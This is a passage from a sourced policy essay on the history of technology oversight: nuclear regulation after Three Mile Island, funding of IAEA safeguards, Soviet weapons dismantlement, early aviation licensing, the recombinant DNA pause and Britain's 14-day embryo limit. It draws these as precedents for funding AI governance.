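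The AEC opened hearings in early 1972 to settle the question for all plants at once. They took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC's own experts disagreed in public about whether the interim rules were good enough, and the final rules changed them in small but important ways. The hearings improved regulation, but they also showed the public that the agency had been more confident than many of its specialists.

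Other disputes showed how the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power could lead it to interpret its duty to regulate narrowly. It said it had no authority over the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers, and it opposed bills that would give it that authority unless coal plants faced the same rules. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

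The AEC's staff imposed many requirements over the industry's protests, so it would be too simple to call the agency a captured regulator. In 1971 it proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from plants about a hundredfold, although most plants already released less than 3 per cent of the limit. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC considered growth more urgent than safety, but never more important. Commissioners could count the reactors that utilities had failed to order, while open safety questions were matters of judgement, and commissioners could expect later research to settle them.

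### The split of 1974

James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1971, told the nuclear industry that the AEC would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's battles. By then critics of nuclear power had made the dual mandate one of their main complaints. The industry also had reason to want a change, because licensing was slow. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency, expecting it to approve plants faster, though some other supporters of the split wanted more caution.

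The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. A new energy research agency took over its laboratories and development programmes, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975. The NRC inherited the AEC's rules, its two-step licensing, most of its regulatory staff, unresolved safety questions and the public's distrust.

The Senate committee paid particular attention to research and wanted the new regulator to have researchers who did not answer to anyone promoting reactors. The AEC's 54 safety-research managers worked on its development side, and contractors did the research itself, mostly in AEC laboratories. Planned operating spending on regulation rose from $54 million in 1974 to $125 million in 1975, of which $53 million was for safety research. For 1977 Congress authorised about $274 million, some $25 million more than the administration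 had requested, according to a White House memorandum (Cannon, 1976, *S. 3107*).

By the late 1970s, the United States had a separate nuclear regulator with a clear safety mandate, strong licensing powers and a budget about five times what its predecessor had spent on regulation in 1974.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The control panel did not make this clear. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

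The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and very little radioactivity got out. Studies of the local population over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But about 144,000 people left the area over five days, and a survey found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new reactors than supported it.

In the accident, a small fault became serious because of what people did next. The AEC and the NRC had concentrated on a sudden break in a large pipe, which was also the main concern of the cooling hearings. That danger was real, but experts had spent years on it while more ordinary faults went largely unstudied. Malfunctions like this one had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning.

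President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* criticised the NRC for being so preoccupied with licensing that it had not put overall safety first. One NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

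The investigators' main example was the "generic" safety problem, one that affected several plants. Once the NRC labeled a problem generic, it could license an individual plant without solving the problem. The Kemeny Commission accepted that this could be reasonable if someone then had to solve the problem by a deadline, but found that the label could be a convenient way to postpone a hard decision. It saw this as a sign of the "old AEC attitude". The staff kept habits they had learned when they had a duty to promote nuclear power, even after Congress removed that duty.

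Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, had also failed. The Kemeny Commission judged that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the event would have been a minor incident, but it did not put all the blame on the operators. According to Physics Today's summary of the findings, the operators were poorly trained, their procedures were unclear, the control room was badly designed, and organisations had not learned from earlier incidents. The investigators held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible for these faults.

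According to Time's *Energy*, the company's training programme had met the NRC's standards, which the investigators called "shallow". The NRC proposed to fine the company $155,000, the most the law allowed. That was tiny compared with the cost of a reactor. General Electric had sold a smaller plant in 1963 for $66 million.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the agency's first five years in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. GAO concluded that the commissioners had not taken control of their organisation. They had set no measurable goals and had no system for judging performance. Without these, the agency could spend five times as much and still not know whether plants were any safer.

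Walker and Wellock note that separating regulation from promotion made it harder for those developing reactors to overrule the regulator's safety decisions. But separation could not by itself produce better training rules, larger fines or a system for learning from small failures. The NRC began to supply some of these after the accident. It tightened the training and testing of operators, placed at least two resident inspectors at each site, and opened an office to study reports from operating plants. These measures had costs for reactor owners, but they dealt with faults that the accident had exposed.

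### Inspection by other operators

The industry responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required it to. The plants pay for INPO, according to Devanney, a nuclear advocate and harsh critic of the NRC. INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect each site against performance standards that the utilities helped write and committed to meeting. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes this as self-regulation through peer review, in which the industry gave INPO enough authority to press individual members to change.

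Companies that compete or guard their independence do not usually accept this. Nuclear utilities did because an accident at one plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. They also had a financial stake in one another. Devanney writes that under the Price-Anderson system, the plants had in effect become each other's insurers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which makes membership voluntary only in theory. If he is right, insurers can penalize a plant for staying out, which a voluntary group cannot do itself.

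The NRC also matters to INPO because it can take away a plant's licence and INPO cannot. A utility that ignores criticism from its peers may later have to answer to an inspector with legal powers. Industry leaders give more credit to INPO itself. The chairman of one large utility said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that the involvement of chief executives was the key to INPO's success. A plant manager can explain away a bad report more easily to a federal inspector than to a chief executive whose peers wrote it.

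Plants performed much better after INPO began its work. Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s. This is weak evidence of INPO's effect, because the NRC changed its rules and inspections in the same period and operators gained decades of experience. Every plant came under both INPO and the NRC, so there is no comparison group of similar reactors without INPO. The figure also measures output rather than safety. A well-run plant probably has fewer unplanned shutdowns and fewer accidents, but a company could also raise output by putting off maintenance.

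INPO's inspection reports might be better evidence, but the public cannot read them. When someone requested INPO documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the NRC (2019) consulted INPO, which confirmed that it considered its reports confidential commercial information. The argument for secrecy is that operators speak more frankly about mistakes when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. That is plausible, and before 1979 the industry's great failing was that plants did not learn from each other's mistakes. The NRC, as the regulator, does hold some of the reports.

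But because of this secrecy, outsiders can't check whether INPO is strict or whether plants fix the faults it finds. The AEC had also kept unwelcome safety findings private, including the experts' doubts about the Detroit reactor and the cooling tests, until outside pressure forced it to deal with them more openly. INPO's inspectors may well be better than the AEC's were, but residents near a plant largely have to trust that they are.

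## How was international control of nuclear technology funded, and was it enough?

The NRC can inspect any commercial reactor in the United States and take away its licence, but no international body has ever had that much power over a country's nuclear programme. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and its inspectors began routine checks of whole national programmes only in the early 1970s, more than 25 years after that test.

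### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, countries would have handed nuclear technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, according to historical and policy research summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). The same organisation would have run the industry and kept it from making weapons, so one budget would have paid for both.

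The plan failed for reasons that had little to do with money. Hatz lists Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The Soviet Union, which did not test its first bomb until 1949, saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent.

In 1953, President Eisenhower tried a different approach called "Atoms for Peace", in which a new international agency would help countries with peaceful nuclear technology. That agency became the IAEA. Its dual mandate, much like the AEC's, is to promote nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Its statute, as quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, applied safeguards to materials and equipment that the IAEA supplied or supervised, so a country that built its own reactor and fuelled it with its own uranium could stay outside the system. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues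 That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, though it also produced much of the system that later restrained them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, closed most of this gap. It required members to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, but exempted the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Hatz reports the argument that such a treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If so, earlier funding would have done little to shorten the delay, because even a well-funded inspectorate would have had almost nowhere to inspect in 1950.

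In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. Safeguards probably helped keep the number low, but many countries also had nuclear-armed allies or little interest in an expensive bomb of their own.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A country tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and reports every change. Inspectors then check the books much as an auditor would. For each site they take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure:

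material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

The result is rarely zero because no measurement is exact, so inspectors need to know how large a gap matters. They use the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors also have a time limit, since a country could turn some materials into a weapon quickly. They aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to the IAEA (2025).

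Accounting works well at a small reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. It is weaker at a large plant that handles plutonium in liquid or powder. If such a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and doors, and install cameras that record any movement or tampering. These measures raise the chance that other governments find out about a diversion in time to respond, but they don't physically prevent one.

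### Forty years of tight budgets

IAEA members pay for safeguards mainly through yearly dues, which follow a United Nations scale. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), the United States and 32 other members paid slightly more than their normal share so that 95 poorer members could pay less. Unlike a user fee, these dues don't rise when a country builds a reactor, so inspectors get more money for extra work only if the members vote for it.

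From the mid-1980s, the IAEA's budget seldom grew in real terms. In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA heads, blame the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the largest Western contributors. The group imposed "zero real growth" on United Nations bodies generally, so their budgets could rise only with inflation, even if their work increased.

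Developing countries had joined the IAEA for help with medicine, farming and power, and GAO found that they insisted on balancing spending on that help with spending on safeguards. The dual mandate thus made oversight more expensive, because members who wanted to pay for more inspection also had to consider paying for more promotion of nuclear technology.

In 2003, the IAEA's regular budget received its first significant increase in over fifteen years. The increase was $15 million on a total of $245 million and was to grow to $25 million by 2007, according to the IAEA press release in the Acronym Institute's *Budget Breakthrough, Mounting Challenges* (2003). The safeguards budget is only part of that total, and it changed roughly as follows.

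| Year | Money for safeguards | Budget policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $93 million, of which $11 million was voluntary | Zero real growth |
| 2004 | About $130 million | First year of the increase |
| 2007 | Just under $145 million | Modest growth |
| 2026 | €172 million, not counting voluntary money | No increase, even for inflation |

The 1997 figures come from GAO. The 2007 figure comes from the Arms Control Association and covers verification as a whole. The 2004 amount is an estimate from a later GAO report, which put the American contribution at $45.3 million, or just over 34 per cent of the safeguards budget. The rows are hard to compare exactly because the dollar's value changed over time.

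By a rough comparison, regular funding for IAEA safeguards grew by perhaps a fifth in real terms between 1997 and 2026. The IAEA spent $82 million on safeguards from its regular budget in 1997, which would be about $165 million now because American prices have about doubled. The 2026 budget is worth around $200 million at recent exchange rates.

The IAEA's safeguards work has also grown. The agency reported for 2024 that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards were still increasing, and that it expected both to keep rising as countries turned to nuclear power. That year its staff carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Bloomberg's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Risks Running Out of Money on US, China Standoff* reported in 2023 that the stockpiles the agency monitors could be used to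 make more than 300,000 weapons. The regular safeguards budget is less than €600 a year per potential weapon.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the total regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. Verification takes 39 per cent of the operating part. The secretariat had asked only for enough to keep up with prices, which it expected to rise by 3.8 per cent a year. Members refused, which cut €51 million from the two-year plan. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries speaking jointly with China, complained that the 2027 update repeated the cut. The EU (2026) warned that such budgets were unsustainable and that the IAEA would probably need more money to meet its legal duties, but said it would support the update.

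Members have also been slow to pay what they agreed. In May 2026 the EU put unpaid dues at €124.2 million, nearly a third of a year's assessment. By June the IAEA had enough cash to operate only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Carlson and Tilemann attribute the crisis to the United States and China, which owe about 45 per cent of the dues between them. Both are nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty does not require either to accept inspections. A member can fall two years behind on its dues before it loses its vote.

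Voluntary contributions fill part of the funding gap. For 2026, the IAEA listed €159.4 million of operating work, across all its programmes, that it could do only if donors paid extra. These contributions keep particular projects running, but donors that can choose which projects to fund also gain influence over an inspectorate that is supposed to be neutral.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its civilian nuclear sites. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where inspectors checked the declared reactors and fuel.

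In the 1980s, inspectors went to the sites Iraq had declared and counted the material it had listed there. Their budgets were tight, but with twice the money they could have counted the same fuel twice as often. They needed to know about the buildings Iraq had not declared and to be able to enter them.

On paper, the IAEA could already ask for a "special inspection" outside declared sites, so the usual explanation, that the law confined inspectors to those sites, is not quite right. GAO notes that the IAEA's Board of Governors "reiterated" this right in 1992 and 1993 rather than creating it. In practice, inspectors had kept to declared sites, and a State Department official told GAO that countries had been reluctant to accept anything more intrusive before Iraq. Such a right is of little use when inspectors have no information about where to look and doubt that member states will back them.

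In 1995 the Board approved the first of two sets of reforms, which covered measures the IAEA could take under existing agreements. Inspectors began to wipe surfaces and collect air, water and soil samples at declared sites, because tiny traces can reveal unreported enrichment or plutonium separation. They also made more unannounced visits and tested equipment that sends data to headquarters.

The second part needed new legal authority, which came from the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that a country can sign on top of its existing safeguards agreement. The country must then report on its whole nuclear industry, including research and trade in nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared or suspect sites at short notice and take samples in more places. This lets them check whether a country's declaration is complete, as well as whether it is correct.

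Members wanted all this without a larger budget. Under a policy called "cost neutrality", they expected savings on old inspections to cover the running costs of the new methods. In 1998, GAO doubted that the savings would be enough, because the IAEA did not yet know how many inspections it could drop and had no long-term plan with costs and dates. The lasting budget increase came in 2003, twelve years after the discovery in Iraq and six years after the Protocol.

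Adoption was also slow, since each country decides for itself. The IAEA counted 27 countries applying both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol in 2002, and 40 in 2003. By June 2026 there were 138, according to the EU. The IAEA had reached its "broader conclusion" for 75 of them, meaning that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity and judged all their nuclear material to be in peaceful use. It was still evaluating the other 63.

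These numbers measure coverage. It is harder to tell how well the stronger system finds secret work, and GAO pointed out in 2005 that the IAEA had no way to measure this. Nobody knows how many secret programmes exist, so nobody can calculate what share inspectors have caught.

The evidence from Iran is mixed. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations there had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Its inspectors could now reach findings about places a government had not declared, but this one came some twenty years after the programme ended. Iran had also stopped applying a rule on reporting the design of new facilities, which made the rest of its programme harder to verify. Then the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025 forced inspectors to leave the country. In July the IAEA told Iran that the check on its highly enriched uranium,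 which should happen monthly, was overdue. In September 2026 Carlson and Tilemann wrote that inspectors were still working at the Russian-supplied power station at Bushehr but were waiting to return to other sites. A larger budget would not have given inspectors access to those sites.

### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

Safeguards never covered the largest stocks of dangerous material, which belonged to the weapons programmes of the nuclear powers. This gap became urgent in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The Soviet system had protected its material far more with guards, closed cities and fear of the police than with careful accounting, and the new governments could hardly afford to pay the guards.

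US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its budget on the problem. The resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme bought equipment and hired contractors to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines, blow up silos, move warheads safely and build secure storage. The Energy Department paid separately for much of the work on fences, alarms and nuclear material accounting at Russian sites.

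The defence programme continued to cost very roughly $400 million a year for two decades. That was about 0.14 per cent of American defence spending in the early 1990s and less than 0.1 per cent by 2012. It was three or four times what the IAEA spent on safeguards worldwide in 1997.

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. By the programme's own count, it had helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles by the time its original agreement with Russia expired in 2013. Russia had announced in 2012 that it would not renew the agreement. A narrower arrangement replaced it, and Russia stopped most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security at the end of 2014.

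Supporters call this programme one of the best bargains in the history of defence spending because it cheaply repaired controls that both superpowers had neglected while they paid for weapons. The price was certainly low, and the theft of enough plutonium for one bomb could have cost far more than the whole programme, although nobody can say how likely a theft was.

The count of destroyed weapons probably overstates what American money achieved. The Soviet Union had already promised to cut its strategic forces when it signed the START treaty in July 1991. American money made the cuts faster and safer, and perhaps made them possible at all in the worst years of the Russian economy, but some would have happened without it. Ukraine's decision to give up its weapons also depended on security assurances and compensation in reactor fuel. Critics in Congress argued that helping Russia pay to scrap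 old missiles left it more money to spend on new ones. This criticism has some merit, but in the 1990s Russia would more likely have left its old missiles and submarines to rot than paid to scrap them itself.

Earlier spending probably could not have avoided the problem. The Soviet government could have paid for better accounting at any time but chose not to. The United States could not have paid for it before the late 1980s, because Moscow would not have let American contractors near a weapons site. The work was cheap in the 1990s partly because Russia was poor and willing to accept help. Once Russia had more money and less interest in cooperation, the Americans lost their access, even though Congress was still willing to pay.

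## Where did oversight arrive early, and why?

Effective oversight of steamboats and factories came decades after the first deaths or injuries. The AEC was in place early but was weak. Three other technologies had better early oversight. Congress began to license American pilots and aircraft in 1926, when regular passenger airlines hardly existed. Biologists paused some of their own genetic experiments in 1974, before any had caused known harm. In 1990 Britain limited research on human embryos to the first 14 days of development, about 25 years before any laboratory came close to that limit.

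### Beacons and licences in one law

The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in 1903. For most of the next 23 years, Americans needed no federal licence to carry passengers by air. Barnstormers, who toured the country doing stunts and selling rides, caused 66 per cent of the fatal accidents in 1924, according to an aviation yearbook.

Companies that hoped to run airlines had good reasons to ask for regulation. Downs explains in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* that they faced a sceptical public and had inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, and no network of airports and marked routes. An Act of 1925 did give them a source of income by letting the Post Office pay private carriers to fly the mail. Large investors were also entering the industry, and they could lose their money if other people's crashes frightened the public away. Herbert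 Hoover, then Commerce Secretary, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government", though Downs considers this not quite accurate.

The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to foster air commerce. He could set up airways, which were mapped routes with beacons and emergency landing fields. The act also required him to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots and set traffic rules. He could suspend or revoke a certificate, but its holder could demand a public hearing within 20 days. Congress left airports to local governments and private firms, partly because some members feared the cost. Others objected to federal control of flying within a single state, so the licensing rules applied only to interstate and foreign flights, while the traffic rules applied to everyone.

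The Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch, the forerunner of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had its first regulations in force by the end of 1926. It wrote them after many conferences with pilots, operators and manufacturers. According to the FAA's chronology, the branch's head, William MacCracken, had helped draft the Air Commerce Act and had been general counsel of an airmail carrier he helped organise, which created an obvious risk of regulatory capture. The branch took no enforcement action until March 1927 and paid little attention to enforcement at first, according to another FAA history. The industry's support for government involvement also had limits. When operators discussed official control of fares and mail rates in 1929, MacCracken, who was about to leave office, opposed it, as TIME's *Flights & Flyers* (1929) reported.

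Two days after President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act, the government requested money for regulation and navigation aids together in the Budget Bureau's *Aircraft in commerce, aids to air navigation* (1926). The first appropriation was $550,000. By 1932, appropriations had grown to $10.4 million, according to FAA figures. Staff grew from 234 in 1927 to 2,407 in 1932, though the FAA's 1932 total includes 897 part-time caretakers.

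These figures combine spending on inspection and airways, so it is impossible to say what safety regulation alone cost, but airways probably took most of the money. In July 1927 the branch took over the Post Office's route from New York to San Francisco, with 518 beacons, 92 landing fields and 143 staff. Combining the two jobs probably helped the regulator politically, because airlines and legislators could see the benefit of a lit route.

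### Did flying become safer?

Nobody can compare accident rates before and after the Act, because the government began publishing safety statistics only in 1927, according to Airlines for America's *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers*. At the early 1930 rates given in TIME's *1.66% Safer*, someone flying 10,000 miles a year on scheduled aircraft could expect to die in the 282nd year, compared with the 36th year on other flights. But the other flights included lessons and joyrides, which would have been more dangerous whatever the law.

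The table below compares federal aviation budgets, from the FAA, with airline safety figures from TIME's *Safety Upstairs*. The budgets are for fiscal years ending in June.

| Year | Appropriation ($ million) | Passenger miles per passenger death (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 9.1 | 22 |
| 1934 | 7.7 | 11 |
| 1935 | 5.5 | 21 |
| 1936 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 1937 | 6.9 | 12 |
| 1938 | 10.9 | 22 |
| 1939 | 14.4 | 82 |

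The table is only weak evidence that federal spending saved lives. Safety seems to have worsened when Congress cut the budget and improved when the money returned, but 1935 had the smallest budget and one of the better safety records. A few crashes also make a large difference to these rates. Nine passengers died in two accidents in 1939, and one more crash that killed seven would have reduced that year's figure from 82 million to about 46 million. Airlines were buying better aircraft in the late 1930s, which may explain some of the improvement.

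### Who investigates the crash?

Congress had told the Secretary to investigate accidents and make their causes public, but the branch kept its findings secret, according to *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000). The branch had a duty to foster airlines, so it had little reason to publicise their failures. Newspapers and politicians began to object in late 1928, but the branch changed its policy only after an airliner crash in March 1931 killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach.

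Publishing the findings did not remove the conflict of interest, because the regulator also ran the beacons and radio stations and could have to investigate an accident that its own equipment had helped to cause. The conflict became acute in 1935, when a senator died in an airline crash. The regulator largely blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the regulator.

In 1938 Congress gave accident investigation to a separate Air Safety Board. Two years later the job passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also controlled airline routes and fares. The National Transportation Safety Board took over in 1967 and became fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, nearly half a century after the original Act. The Aeronautics Branch had a dual mandate like the AEC's, but that mandate probably did less damage because airline crashes were frequent and public, whereas the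 AEC could treat a serious reactor accident as a remote possibility.

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 came early in the history of regular passenger service, but late by other measures. Western Air Express, one of the first American airlines to offer such service, carried its first passengers three days after Coolidge signed the Act. But barnstormers' passengers had been dying for years, and Downs notes that the United States was by then one of the few nations without a national policy on civil aviation.

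### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University and his colleagues worried that the technique might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or put cancer-causing genes into harmless microbes. In 1974 they published an open letter asking researchers to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the request received considerable support.

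In February 1975 a group made up almost entirely of life scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They recommended extending the pause and proposed a way to match safety precautions to each experiment's risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, based its June 1976 guidelines on their recommendations. An NIH advisory committee had begun work on the guidelines soon after Berg's letter.

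Under the guidelines, a biologist who wanted to put a foreign gene into a bacterium first had to find the experiment's risk class. This determined how secure the laboratory had to be and whether the bacterium had to be a weakened strain unlikely to survive outside the lab. A committee at the university checked the laboratory's precautions, and the NIH committee advised on new or doubtful cases. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment, including deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment.

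NIH could enforce its rules without a new law because it made compliance a condition of its grants. Few academic biologists could work without federal money, so losing a grant was a serious penalty. In 1981 NIH withdrew funding from Martin Cline, a California doctor who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval. Oversight also cost little because it relied on part-time experts and an agency that already reviewed research proposals.

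A company that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines. This gap was small at first because few such companies existed, but Genentech, one of the earliest, opened the same year NIH issued the guidelines. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered several bills to cover private laboratories, but none became law. Many scientists opposed them, partly because new evidence suggested the dangers were smaller than Berg's group had feared. NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily.

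Some cities went beyond the federal guidelines. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, set up a review board of local citizens who were not specialists in the research. The board held public meetings twice a week in the autumn of 1976, where scientists from the two universities explained their plans. The city council had threatened to ban the research completely if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that required regular inspections and a city biohazards committee. Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which is good evidence that strict local rules did not drive companies away, though the two universities would have attracted them in any case.

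### Did the scientists leave too much out?

Critics of Asilomar say the scientists defined the problem too narrowly. The conference focused on accidental release from laboratories and left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. The participants also had an interest in resuming their research, and NIH had to regulate research it was funding. Issues in Science and Technology adds that the scientists' self-policing was only a small part of the process, and that much of the rest was public negotiation in places such as Cambridge.

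Berg later replied that the conference had little time and that laboratory safety was urgent, while the other uses were still some way off. The NIH committee's record partly supports him, because its narrow start did not prevent it from taking on wider questions. It began reviewing proposals for human gene therapy in the 1980s, several years before the first approved trial in 1990. Biological weapons are a harder case for him. The Soviet Union was then starting a large secret programme that used genetic engineering, and NIH grant conditions could not influence it. A broader agenda at Asilomar might have drawn attention to the danger, but could hardly have stopped the programme.

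It is also unclear how much harm the guidelines prevented. Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA research of this kind. The precautions may have helped, but the original danger was probably small, because there was still no outbreak after NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards and exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The guidelines did allow research to restart under rules that were easy to loosen, which is close to what Collingridge recommended when a technology's effects are unknown.

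### Fourteen days

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. The British government appointed a committee of inquiry in 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its report of July 1984 recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Warnock later named these as the committee's two best achievements, according to PET's *Meeting Mary Warnock*.

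The limit has a basis in biology. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, appears at about 14 or 15 days. After that, an embryo can no longer split into twins. These facts do not settle whether the embryo has moral rights, and people who objected to all embryo research had no reason to accept the limit. But the limit was practical, because a scientist and an inspector could agree on whether someone had broken it.

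British embryo researchers had a strong reason to want regulation. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, though the bill later ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body. Researchers could point to it when opponents said the research was out of control.

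Parliament turned most of Warnock's scheme into law with the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. The Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began licensing clinics and laboratories in 1991. Working without a licence became a crime, and the HFEA could not license embryo research beyond 14 days of development or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the Act applied to private clinics as well as publicly funded researchers.

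Clinics pay fees to the HFEA, and the government adds a grant. Fee income varies with the number of treatments, which makes planning difficult. The HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* says that the authority spent more than its income that year and that its funding model is inherently volatile.

The 14-day limit was easy to keep until 2016 because nobody could reach it. Scientists could keep human embryos alive in a dish for only about nine days, until two teams reached 12 or 13 that year. The limit has since restricted research. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending it to 28 days, and BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* says this could help researchers understand miscarriage and genetic conditions.

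Only Parliament can make that change. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker praised Warnock's work but warned that a country that legislates first risks falling behind. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, argued the same month that Britain could lose public trust as well as useful research if it fails to reform the law. An early law can become outdated as the technology changes, but 26 years of little conflict over the limit is a good result for a rule that Parliament wrote with so little evidence.

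### Why these three?

In all three cases, the people developing the technology wanted the public to trust it. Airlines needed passengers and insurers, American biologists wanted to avoid an accident or a harsher law, and British embryologists faced a possible ban. Many steamboat owners and businessmen also supported parts of the Act of 1852, but by then Americans had been travelling by steamboat for 45 years. Passengers kept buying tickets despite the explosions because they often had no better way to travel. An air passenger in 1926 could take the train instead, so airlines had more to lose from a reputation for danger.

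Having a single main funder sped up oversight but was not essential. NIH issued its guidelines less than two years after Berg's letter because it already controlled most of the relevant grants. British IVF had no such funder, since private clinics could pay for their own work. Statutory licensing began 13 years after the first IVF birth. In aviation, the Post Office was the airlines' main source of income and could have put safety conditions in its mail contracts. But most barnstormers carried no mail, so Congress needed a general licensing law to reach them.

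It also helped that few people worked with recombinant DNA or human embryos in the 1970s and 1980s, and that most of them knew each other and had similar training. Vermeer considers this kind of like-minded expert community important to successful governance. Aviation shows that a regulator can manage without one, but that doing so takes more staff and money. The Aeronautics Branch needed inspectors, examining doctors and a growing budget to regulate thousands of pilots scattered across the country.

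A clear line mattered least for getting oversight started. Only the embryo rule had a limit that anyone could easily check, which was 14 days. Deciding whether an aircraft was airworthy always involved judgement, and NIH kept moving experiments between risk classes as it learned more. Those adjustments made its guidelines less tidy than the 14-day rule but much easier to correct.

Nuclear power had several of these advantages too. Only a few companies could build or run a reactor, and none could do so without the AEC's permission, yet oversight was weak. The main difference from aviation was that airlines lost customers after a crash, while utilities had captive customers and a legal cap on what they would owe after an accident. Utilities wanted the public to trust reactors, but until Three Mile Island they could have that trust without strict regulation.

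## Did reserving a share of the research budget for social questions work?

In 1976 NIH began using its grants to make biologists handle recombinant DNA safely. From 1990 its ELSI programme also paid scholars to study the ethical, legal and social implications of genetic research, with money from the same research budget. ELSI is the closest precedent for tying governance funding to research funding, as in the call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

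### A reply to a reporter

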